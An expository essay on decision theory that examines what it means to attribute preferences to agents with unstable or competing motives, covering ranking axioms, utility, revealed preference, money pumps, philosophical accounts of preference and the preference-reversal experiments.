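# Preferences as a description of agents driven by unstable, competing motives

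## What it means to say that an agent has preferences

In decision theory, a preference is an attitude or disposition that favours one option over another. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, and philosophers use them in theories of rational choice and of welfare. Both attribute preferences to households, committees and firms as well as to individuals. In the simplest cases, someone who prefers tea to coffee will order tea when a café sells both.

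Suppose a customer orders tea on some mornings and coffee on others. It is wrong to say she prefers tea on the mornings she orders coffee, and calling her indifferent ignores a pattern if she tends to order coffee after a bad night's sleep. Perhaps she has a ranking that depends on how tired she is. Or perhaps she has no settled ranking, only several motives (a wish to be alert, a wish to sleep that night, a liking for the taste of tea) whose strength varies from day to day, and her order depends on which is strongest at the time. A motive here is any factor within an agent that favours some options over others. The question is what it means to say that such an agent prefers one thing to another, and when saying so stops being a useful simplification.

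### Conditions on a ranking

Theorists usually start from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B if she ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B if she weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and she is indifferent between them if she weakly prefers each to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two axioms, completeness and transitivity, which turn these pairwise comparisons into a preference ordering. Economists who use the ordering to predict behaviour also rely on three conditions that they seldom write down: context independence, stability and choice determination. The examples below illustrate the conditions with tea, coffee and water as the options.

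| Condition | Requirement | Met | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | She ranks tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water | She ranks both tea and coffee over water but has no view on tea against coffee |
| Transitivity | If she ranks A at least as high as B, and B as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C | Tea over coffee, coffee over water, tea over water | Tea over coffee, coffee over water, water over tea |
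| Context independence | Her ranking of two options does not depend on the other options or on the circumstances of choice | She ranks tea over coffee whether or not the café has water | She ranks tea over coffee when the café has no water, and coffee over tea when it has |
| Stability | Her ranking stays largely the same over the period in question | Tea, coffee, water, in that order, all month | Coffee moves to the top in the second week |
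| Choice determination | She never picks an option when she knows of an available one that she prefers | She ranks tea first, knows the café has all three, and orders tea | She ranks tea first, knows the café has all three, and orders coffee |

A gap in a ranking differs from indifference. If the customer is indifferent between tea and coffee, adding a free biscuit to the tea should make her prefer it, but if she has no ranking of the two, she may still have no preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), some gaps close in exactly one way once the agent reflects or learns more, while others could close in several ways. Some may never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Many gaps do no harm, since someone who knows that she wants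 tea most doesn't need to rank the rest of the menu.

Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison is sensible. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she cannot taste a difference, she takes the less sugary cup. She can tell one lump from three, and between them she prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

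Violations of context independence can be even more reasonable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. Adding cocaine to the options reversed his choice between tea and home, presumably because he learned something about the friend from the offer.

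One can repair such cases by describing the options more finely. Tea with a friend who is offering cocaine is arguably a different option from tea with a friend who is not, in which case no preference has reversed. Likewise, the café customer may have a steady ranking of "coffee after a bad night", "tea after a bad night" and so on. But carried through, this approach replaces drinks with complete states of the world that differ in everything the agent might care about, and nobody could form a complete ranking of those. Without a limit on redescription, the conditions also stop excluding anything, since, as Gustafsson points out, every apparent violation disappears under a fine enough description. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Testing anybody's preferences for consistency then requires a prior view about what it is rational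 to care about.

### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. One is easy to build for a small ranking. Suppose the customer ranks tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water. Each drink's score can be the number of drinks it equals or beats in her ranking, including itself. Tea then scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1, which reproduces the ranking.

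Completeness guarantees that every pair of drinks has a result to count. Transitivity ensures that the counts match the ranking. If tea equals or beats coffee, then tea also equals or beats everything that coffee equals or beats, so tea's count cannot be lower. If she strictly prefers tea, its count is higher by at least one, because tea's count includes tea and coffee's does not. The argument works for any finite set of options (infinite sets need further technical conditions). It does not work for a cycle, which would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(water) > u(tea), and no numbers satisfy that. Nor does it work for an incomplete ranking. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so they would imply indifference or a preference between options that the agent has not ranked.

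Only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Scores of 100, 2 and −7 represent the customer's ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, so it makes no sense to say that she likes tea three times as much as water. Averaging the numbers is misleading for the same reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of two options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of two options with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

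Choice under uncertainty therefore takes more than a ranking of outcomes. The agent also needs credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities), and the sizes of the differences between her utilities must be meaningful. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence in that outcome. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived such utilities from preferences over lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, we can find Bangkok's utility from the lottery between those two that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way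 up. The method needs two more axioms. Under independence, replacing a prize in a lottery with a better one at the same odds improves the lottery. Under continuity, if she ranks A over B over C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other one is worse. Even then, the utilities can't be compared between people, because two travellers with identical rankings may differ greatly in how much they care.

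### Reading preferences off choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, so that the theory of the consumer would not depend on mental states. A decade later he described the method as comparing costs. If a shopper's preferences are consistent, an observer who knows what she bought, and what other bundles of goods would have cost her at the same prices, can infer which bundles she prefers. A preference inferred from choices in this way, or defined by them, is called a revealed preference.

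If a shopper buys bundle X when bundle Y was cheaper, she reveals a preference for X over Y, because she could have afforded Y. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, she must not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In the axiom's general form, which also covers menus without prices, an agent who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X from another menu that contains both.

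*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a pair of purchases that breaks the axiom. In the numbers below, the goods are packets of tea and coffee.

| | Cost of 1 tea and 2 coffees | Cost of 2 teas and 1 coffee | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (tea $1, coffee $2) | $5 | $4 | 1 tea and 2 coffees |
| Week 2 (tea $2, coffee $1) | $4 | $5 | 2 teas and 1 coffee |

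Each week she buys one bundle for $5 when she could have bought the other for $4. If she always wants more of both goods, her first purchase implies that she strictly prefers the coffee-heavy bundle to the tea-heavy one, and her second implies the opposite, so no single utility function fits both purchases.

The weak axiom covers only pairs of bundles, so a shopper can satisfy it even if their choices form a cycle of three or more. Economists therefore also use a generalised axiom that rules out revealed cycles of any length. Sydney Afriat proved the central result in 1967, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A finite record of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the whole record. "Strictly increasing" means that the shopper always wants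 more. Without some assumption of this kind, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, every possible record fits, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything. An observer therefore has to assume something about what the agent wants in order to infer its preferences from its choices.

### The money pump

The usual argument that a cyclic ranking is irrational is that it leaves the agent open to exploitation. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, an academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the prestige is worth the small loss of salary. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in salary is large. The dean charges her $20 to swap her full professorship for the assistant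 post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

This works only on someone short-sighted. Suppose the dean charges only for the last swap and she knows all the offers in advance. She can foresee that once she holds the associate contract, she will pay to get the full professorship back. Taking the associate contract would therefore leave her with the full professorship and $20 less. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she keeps it and never pays.

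Gustafsson's answer is to ask for the money first. In the professorship example, the dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20 and end the matter. If she refuses, he offers the associate post. If she refuses that, he offers the assistant post, and if she refuses that too, she keeps the full professorship for nothing. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the last offer she would take the assistant post over the full professorship. The offer before it is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. Refusing to pay at the start would leave her an associate professor, so she pays as long as she prefers the full professorship minus $20 to that. She could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers, but given her preferences, she could not count on herself to do so.

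According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the money-pump argument assumes that the agent can trade the options against something like money and that, however much she has already paid, she would always give up some further sum for the next swap. Other critics reply that a resolute agent could make a plan and stick to it, a defence that Gustafsson rejects. The argument's conclusion is about what rationality requires, so someone may accept it and still find cycles in her own choices.

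Money pumps also give economists a way to measure inconsistency. A trader who each week sold the tea and coffee shopper the bundle she chose, and bought from her the one she passed over, would make $1 a week, or $2 over the fortnight, and end with the same stock. Lanier and colleagues warn against reading every such profit as a sign of irrationality. Suppose a household buys one unit of each of two goods at $1 apiece, then two units of each at $2 apiece. A trader using the same method would lose $2 in the first period and gain $4 in the second. But the household may want more of both goods in the second period because of a holiday, whatever they cost. These purchases satisfy the generalised axiom, which fails only where a trader can profit overall without losing money in any round. The size of a violation matters as well. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique,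 Lee and Shum, 2011) found many breaches of the axioms in a panel of food purchases, most of them worth little money.

### What the attribution is for

People may attribute preferences to an agent to summarise its past choices, predict new ones, explain its behaviour, or work out how to deal with it. A description can be useful for one of these purposes but not for another.

Suppose the café customer ordered tea on eighteen of thirty mornings, always after a good night's sleep, and coffee on the other twelve, always after a bad one. "She prefers tea" is a poor summary because it is wrong on twelve mornings. A list of thirty separate rankings, one for each date, matches every order but cannot predict the next one. "Coffee after a bad night, otherwise tea" also matches every order, and it lets an observer who knows how she slept predict what she will order. A barista who does not know how she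 slept should guess tea, and he will be right about 60% of the time if the pattern holds.

Explaining her choice is harder. If her preference is defined as whatever she chooses, then "she ordered coffee because she preferred it" only repeats that she ordered coffee. An explanation has to include something besides the order, such as a belief that coffee will keep her awake through a meeting and a wish to be awake for it. The rule about bad nights could hold whether she has such a belief or just orders coffee out of habit.

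How much someone needs to know about her depends on what they are trying to do. The café owner, deciding how much of each drink to stock, only needs to know the proportions in which she orders them. A friend who wants to bring her a drink she will be glad of has to know how she slept, and perhaps also whether she regrets the coffee by evening.

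## Whether a preference is a pattern of choice, a state of mind or a disposition

Economists and philosophers disagree about what the word "preference" refers to, much as the café owner and the friend want to know different things about the customer. Many economists use it as a compact description of what she orders. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to mean a mental evaluation that ranks one drink above the other. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, identifies it with a disposition to choose one drink given certain beliefs, whatever produces that disposition. The disagreement matters most when an agent's motives conflict, because the accounts differ on whether she must settle the conflict before she has a preference.

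### Patterns of choice

In economists' usage, an agent prefers A to B if she chooses A over B, or would do so if she faced the choice. Most philosophers who write about decision theory reject this usage, but Thoma (2021) defends it in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Its defenders need not doubt that mental states exist. Beck (2024), who rejects the usage in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, grants that an economist can use "prefer" in this technical sense at work and still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning that she values it more.

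The case for the technical sense is that one model can cover choices with different causes. People choose out of habit, impulse, a sense of duty or long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. An economist who deliberately leaves the causes unexamined can still model all these choices, and those of rats and pigeons, as long as they are consistent. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, economists who also built a model of temptation, defended a position of this kind in their 2008 paper "The Case for Mindless Economics". Guala thinks they cared more about keeping psychology out of economics than about reviving behaviourism, the programme of replacing talk of mental states with talk of behaviour. He objects that they use "mental" to mean "neural", although most psychological theories of choice are not about the brain.

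On this account, competition between an agent's motives doesn't affect what she prefers unless it changes what she would choose. Suppose two customers order tea on exactly the same mornings. One never thinks about coffee, and the other argues with herself every time about whether to have it. If they would also make the same choices in other circumstances, they have the same preferences. Neither can act against her preference, because her choice determines what it is. This description is enough for the café owner, but a friend may well want to know about the second customer's conflict.

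Suppose the definition covers only actual choices, and an agent prefers A to B if she never picks B when A is available. Someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast then prefers each to the other, since she has never picked either over the other. Including the choices she would make avoids this result. But Hausman replies that a claim about what she would choose is a prediction, and that it attributes to her a disposition to pick the toast if she believed that both were on offer. He counts a disposition to choose that depends on a belief as a mental preference.

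A second objection is the circularity described earlier. If preferring tea just is choosing tea, the preference cannot cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that explanations can work by unification, which here means showing that a single choice belongs to a wider pattern, without citing causes. For example, a customer's order of tea makes more sense once we know that the customer orders tea after every good night's sleep. Thoma accepts that this explanation is thin, and she agrees with the critics that people usually also want to know the reasons for a choice. But she argues that mental preferences do not supply those reasons either, as the coffee-and-tea case below illustrates.

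### Two diners at the same pizzeria

The best-known objection to reading preferences off choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example from Guala, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent has the opposite preference and believes that both are open, so he goes to Bella Napoli too.

An observer could work out each man's preferences from his beliefs, or infer something about his beliefs from his preferences, but could not determine either from his choice alone. A behaviourist who adds beliefs to the account brings back the kind of mental state she wanted to do without. If she tries to define beliefs by behaviour, she needs to know the preferences first.

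The problem gets worse when people's choices depend on what they expect of each other. Tony gives nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair because he thinks nobody else will, though he will be sorry if it doesn't take place. Vincent gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs, and he would give nothing even if everyone else contributed. An economist who sees only the empty collection box cannot tell what game the neighbours are playing, and so cannot tell whether a promise that others will pay would lead them to give.

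Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists can describe options as the agent believes them to be and still identify preference with choice. Tony did not see Vesuvio as an option, so he did not reject it, and his choice of Bella Napoli does not reveal that he preferred it to Vesuvio. Similarly, someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream has not revealed a taste for wasabi.

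Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice. Vincent chose to eat at Bella Napoli when he could have eaten at Vesuvio, while Tony chose Bella Napoli believing that he could not eat at Vesuvio. An observer cannot see that difference by watching them enter the restaurant and has to find out what they believe, which Hausman thinks will involve assumptions about their preferences in the mental sense. He allows that Thoma could leave attributing beliefs to others, since economists need no theory of how to do it. Her reply saves the definition, but an observer can no longer apply it using only a record of purchases. That would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to do without mental states altogether, but it matters less to Thoma, because she wants to leave unexamined only what motivates people.

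Hausman also points out that people have preferences over things they never get to choose. A voter prefers one candidate to win, but she chooses only how to vote. In a game where one player moves first, her best move depends on how she ranks the outcomes the second player will then choose between. The economist needs that ranking to describe the game, but the first player cannot reveal it by choosing among those outcomes. A defender of the pattern account can again appeal to what a person would choose if it were up to her, which leads back to the dispute over bran flakes and toast.

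### Evaluations in the mind

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman argues that economists in practice treat preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations", whatever they say about revealed preference. The evaluations are comparative because they rank options against each other, and subjective because they rank them as the agent understands them. They are total because they take in everything that influences her choice apart from her beliefs and constraints. If Jill cares about both her own enjoyment and her uncle's welfare, a ranking of her options by only one of these is partial and will not reliably predict what she does.

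The argument for totality starts from choice determination, the condition that an agent never knowingly passes up an option she prefers. If Jill's preferences did not include her sense of duty, she could prefer going to the cinema but spend the evening with her uncle out of duty. Economists who want to predict her choice from preferences, beliefs and constraints therefore have to treat her preferences as reflecting duty, along with habit, fear and anything else that influences her choice.

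On this account, an agent forms a preference only after weighing her competing motives, so someone still torn between coffee and tea has a gap in her ranking. Hausman calls a complete and transitive ranking of everything a "remarkable intellectual achievement", and he doesn't think anyone has one. Economists assume that the weighing has already happened and do not model it. Hausman thinks this is reasonable when the options are few and familiar, as they might be for a car buyer with a shortlist. It is a poor assumption for anyone who wants to understand the deliberation itself. A total ranking can also be unwise, since parts of it may rest on a whim and it may collapse when the agent thinks it over.

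Thoma doubts that people usually form such evaluations. She describes a tired person on an ordinary morning who thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. The person never forms an attitude to "coffee on a morning when I have no important meeting and am not running late". If she did have a meeting, the thought of it would stop her from reaching for the coffee. Her liking for coffee and her dislike of being nervous both affect what she does, but they can lead directly to a choice, without first producing a verdict that causes it. Her choices may still be consistent, since people can learn or evolve habits that help them avoid trouble. Her choices may even be rational. Thoma cites experiments in which people were often more satisfied afterwards with decisions they had made without weighing reasons.

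This is a strong argument against the view that preferences are conscious conclusions. It is weaker against Hausman, who says he uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choice, whatever its source. But the more broadly he defines evaluation, the less we can learn from his account about the agent's mind.

The philosopher Erik Angner argued in 2018 that economists don't need a definition of preference, whether Hausman's or anyone else's. The economists who built the post-war theory took preference as a basic term and refused to explain where preferences come from. Economists use the word as the axioms specify, and can do their work without a definition. Angner adds that findings in cognitive science and considerations from evolution count against the idea that people make evaluations as demanding as those he takes Hausman to describe. Hausman replies that he never asked economists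 to model a grand weighing of considerations, because people cannot carry one out.

Angner's view is attractive when a person's motives are unstable, because an economist can use a preference ordering where it fits that person's choices, and drop it where it does not, without deciding what was going on in their head. But the axioms cannot settle what counts as a preference. The coffee drinker with cyclic tastes in sugar violates transitivity, yet we still describe her as having preferences. We need some idea of what a preference is before we can say that hers form a cycle.

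### Tea before a stressful meeting

Thoma makes her main argument with an example similar to that of the café customer. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available on both days. He knows her well and explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would leave her less nervous.

Suppose the flatmate tries to state this as a preference ordering. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", no stable strict preference fits both mornings unless she sometimes acts against it. Indifference would fit both choices, but he knows that on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had mislaid it and she'd had to look for it, which an indifferent person would not bother to do. So he describes the options more finely, as "coffee on an ordinary morning", "tea before a stressful meeting"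 and so on. That restores context independence. To cover further mornings, he may have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is visiting.

Each addition makes past choices easier to fit but new ones harder to predict. The café customer's thirty mornings show where prediction fails.

| What the description of a drink includes | Kinds of morning | What an observer can do with the record |
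|---|---|---|
| Only the drink | 1 | Find that no strict preference fits, since she ordered both |
| The drink and how she slept | 2 | Fit every order and predict the next one from how she slept |
| The drink, how she slept and four more yes-or-no facts | 32 | Predict only if the next morning matches one already in the record, and at least two kinds are missing |
| The drink and the date | 30 so far | Fit every order and predict nothing |

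Once the description includes the date, each pair of options occurs only once. The customer could have ordered in any of 2³⁰ sequences, more than a billion, and each would fit some ranking. The same is true of any description so detailed that no two mornings match. To make a prediction, the observer has to treat some mornings as alike, which means assuming that the differences between them don't affect what the customer orders.

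Describing options in more detail also creates comparisons that no choice could reveal. A complete ranking has to place "tea before a stressful meeting" above, below or level with "coffee on an ordinary morning", but a customer choosing a drink cannot also choose what kind of morning it is.

Motives are easier to carry over to new cases. An observer who knows that a bad night draws the customer towards coffee and a sore throat draws her towards tea has some basis for predicting her choice when she arrives with a sore throat after a good night. If she has slept badly as well, he needs to know which pull is stronger. Thoma thinks this is why everyday explanations cite broad attitudes, such as a liking for the taste of coffee, which bear on thousands of different mornings. She imagines asking a child why he swapped one picture card for another and hearing "because I preferred it". A full description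 of the card would not help, because we still would not know which features he wanted and which he put up with. So even if preferences over finely described options were mental states, they would explain very little. She concludes that economists may as well treat them as descriptions of choice, and use the patterns in those choices to infer the broader desires behind them.

Hausman replies that choices are described no more finely than attitudes. The flatmate saw only that she had coffee one day and tea the next. However many mornings he observes, he will be surprised when she has tea on a calm day because her throat is sore. In Hausman's view, context independence is an idealisation on either account. It does no harm when the circumstances left out of the description do not affect the choice.

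That leaves the problem of which circumstances to include. Thoma proposes that the description should fit the agent's beliefs and mention a feature whenever believing it present or absent would change what she chooses in some situation. Beck asks why those features matter and others do not. The natural answer is that her motives respond to them. If so, the proposal in effect requires information about her motives. Beck is right that an observer cannot list the features without learning something about what moves her. But the observer can learn that meetings change her order without learning the reason, which is what Thoma wants to leave out.

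In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) considers agents with several desires. Their desires for simple things, such as a pleasant taste or calm nerves, may permit more than one ranking of complete outcomes, in which case no single ordering underlies their motives. She argues that the case for avoiding cyclic preferences then depends on whether the agent wants her dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across contexts. If the agent does not, she can escape a money pump in other ways, such as departing from her preferences at the crucial moment.

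### Dispositions with different causes

Guala starts from everyday dispositions. Salt is soluble, meaning it dissolves if put in water, and people knew this long before they knew any chemistry. A statement about a disposition links circumstances to behaviour and leaves out the process between them. For a preference, the circumstances include what the agent believes. Tony is disposed to go to Vesuvio when he believes it is open, and he still has that disposition on the night he eats at Bella Napoli.

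The process that produces a choice can differ from one occasion to the next. Tony was once sick after eating a pepperoni pizza, and he has since refused pepperoni three times. The first time, he felt a surge of disgust. The second time, he felt nothing, but he remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he avoided it out of habit. Guala says that Tony had the same preference throughout. On this account, an agent can have a preference without having settled anything in her mind, even if different motives produce her choices at different times, as long as the choices follow a stable rule.

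Knowing the disposition does not tell us why she has it. Molière mocked a doctor who said that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Guala therefore distinguishes the work of economists, who use preferences to explain behaviour, from that of psychologists, who try to explain the preferences. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, does both. It describes a disposition by assigning values to gains and losses measured from a reference point, usually the status quo, with losses counting for more than equal gains. It also offers a psychological explanation of why the disposition has this form, based on how people simplify a decision before they evaluate it.

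Some agents' preferences are explained by rules or procedures rather than psychology. Vincent wants to spend every holiday in the mountains and his partner Margie wants to spend every one by the sea, so the family has a rule that each gets half. As a household they treat mountains and sea as complements, though none of them does so individually. Guala also compares a car buyer and a hiring committee that both rank their options in a circle, the buyer because of a mental shortcut and the committee because of its voting rule. Reframing the options might help the buyer, but only a change of procedure would help the committee. In his view, sociology explains the preferences of committees, engineering those of robots and psychology those of humans.

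Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real mental states, as real as electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly. They are sympathetic to functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays in producing behaviour. A functionalist could say that a committee has mental states too, if something in its procedures plays the right role. Guala grants that the disagreement is partly about words, but he objects that calling all these states mental would be useful only if one science could explain them all. He sees no prospect of a psychology that covers people, committees and crabs. Hausman has accepted this point and now offers his account only for human preferences.

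Beck, who is also sympathetic to functionalism, uses the coffee example to show what such accounts add to a pattern of choice. An observer who sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings could accurately summarize the choices he has seen with a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. That function would still be false as a claim about the process that produces her choices, because a meeting would make her choose tea. Thoma can reach the same verdict, since her definition includes the choices an agent would make. The remaining difference is that Beck takes the utility function to rule out some causes of those choices, while Thoma takes no position on the causes.

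### Responding to costs

If crabs and committees can have preferences, we need a way to tell when they do. Guala proposes varying the benefits and drawbacks of the options and checking whether behaviour changes systematically. An observer can then look for the point where the agent is indifferent between the options. For example, Tony usually eats at Vesuvio, but he would go elsewhere if it charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza.

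Guala cites two animal studies. In 2007, Holm, Ritz and Ladewig made laboratory mice work to obtain different types of water. The animals' behaviour fitted a well-defined demand curve, which relates how much of something an agent takes to its price or, in this case, to the effort required. Elwood and Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. The crab study is directly relevant to competing motives, because the shock drives the animal out while the quality of the shell keeps it in. The crab's response to the shock therefore depends on what it would give up by leaving. This is evidence of a trade-off, but comparing good and poor shells does not establish a ranking of everything a crab might want.

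The same method can measure how far a motive shifts from day to day. Suppose the café charges the same price for tea and coffee. After a good night the customer orders tea, and she switches to coffee only when it is more than $1 cheaper. After a bad night she orders coffee, and she switches to tea only when coffee costs over $2 more. A bad night therefore makes coffee worth $3 more to her, relative to tea. The café owner could use that figure to set prices without knowing whether tiredness changes the customer's tastes or only her expectations of the day.

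An agent can meet this criterion without having a preference ordering. Guala accepts that an agent with cyclic rankings has preferences, and such an agent may respond to every change in price. A systematic response therefore shows that incentives affect the agent's choices, but not that the agent has one stable ranking. The criterion also applies whether or not the agent has a mind. In that respect it resembles Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which allows an observer to attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they help to predict.

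At the other extreme, some choices do not respond to costs at all. Guala imagines that Vincent has a cocaine habit that no price would change, and says that choice theory cannot explain it. He adds that this is a simplification, because even addicts usually buy less when the price rises far enough. He treats moral commitment the same way. The theory covers people who would accept a large enough bribe, but not those who would refuse every bribe.

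The incorruptible person's choices fit a ranking that puts every honest option above every dishonest one, so on the pattern account she has an unusually clear preference. For Hausman, her honesty is part of her total evaluation. For Guala, she makes no trade-off, so there is nothing for a preference to explain. An observer could rarely be sure that someone is incorruptible, since a person who has refused every bribe so far might still accept a larger one.

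## How far people's choices shift, and whether noise explains it

The café customer orders coffee after a bad night, which is a sensible reason to change her order. Experimenters can also shift people's apparent preferences with changes that seem to give people no reason to change their minds, such as asking for a price instead of a choice. Some psychologists conclude that people often have no preference until somebody asks for one. Others, along with many economists, think people have stable preferences and make random errors in acting on them. If the errors are random, people should be inconsistent mostly when two options are close in value, and an experimenter should not be able to steer the inconsistencies in one direction.

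### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in the 1960s that people attend mainly to the odds when they choose between bets, but mainly to the amounts of money when they put a price on one. They reasoned that someone might therefore choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

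- The P bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the P bet pays $3.95 and the $ bet pays $3.94. In the first experiment, students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each bet. In the second experiment, they named the highest price they would pay to play. The bets were imaginary in both experiments.

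In the third experiment, the students played for money. After a student named a selling price for a bet, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, he bought the bet for that amount, and otherwise the student played it. Naming a price other than what the bet was worth to them could therefore only hurt students, by losing them a sale they wanted if the price was too high or forcing one they would regret if it was too low. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, and was reminded of the earlier answers before the third.

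| | Students | Of the times they chose the P bet, how often they priced the $ bet higher | Of the times they chose the $ bet, how often they priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed their preference every time they had chosen a P bet. The students were not indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preference for the P bet at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), whether or not they later reversed it.

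Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, raising the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's made students more likely to price the $ bet above the P bet but had no effect on their choices. The sizes of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

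Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen ways in which the result might be an artefact, including that subjects might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out, but the reversals remained. People who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70% of the time when they played for money. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews later attempts to discredit the result. He and Lichtenstein had already found the pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of those who chose the P bet in one pair asked a higher price for the $ bet.

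Markets can reduce preference reversals. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) compared market and non-market settings with different incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic credits this work and an earlier study by Chu and Chu with finally eradicating reversals, in markets that repeated the task and penalised inconsistency harshly. Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's result more cautiously, as a reduction. Fewer reversals could mean that people in such markets are discovering what they prefer, or only that they are learning to give answers that match.

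### Where the inconsistency comes from

A reversal could mean that someone's preferences form a cycle. Suppose she chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. If she is indifferent between each bet and its price, she prefers the P bet to the $ bet, values the $ bet the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and values $4 the same as the P bet, which no transitive ranking allows. But her prices may not match what she would choose between each bet and cash, in which case the reversal doesn't show a cycle.

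In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices, say $5. Someone who chose the P bet over the $ bet could answer these two questions in four ways.

| P bet or $5? | $ bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $ bet | Her choices form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | She priced the $ bet too high, since she asked $6 for it but takes $5 instead |
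| P bet | $ bet | She priced the P bet too low, since she asked $4 for it but turns down $5 |
| P bet | $5 | She priced the $ bet too high and the P bet too low |

Only 10% of the reversals were cycles. Overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two thirds, and the other two patterns made up about a quarter. Most people who reversed therefore had transitive choices but violated procedure invariance, the condition that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. "Overpricing" here means only that the price was higher than the person's choices imply. Slovic points out that this does not show that the choices express the person's true preference and the prices are biased.

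Reversals seem to occur partly because a question about money draws attention to amounts of money. When experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

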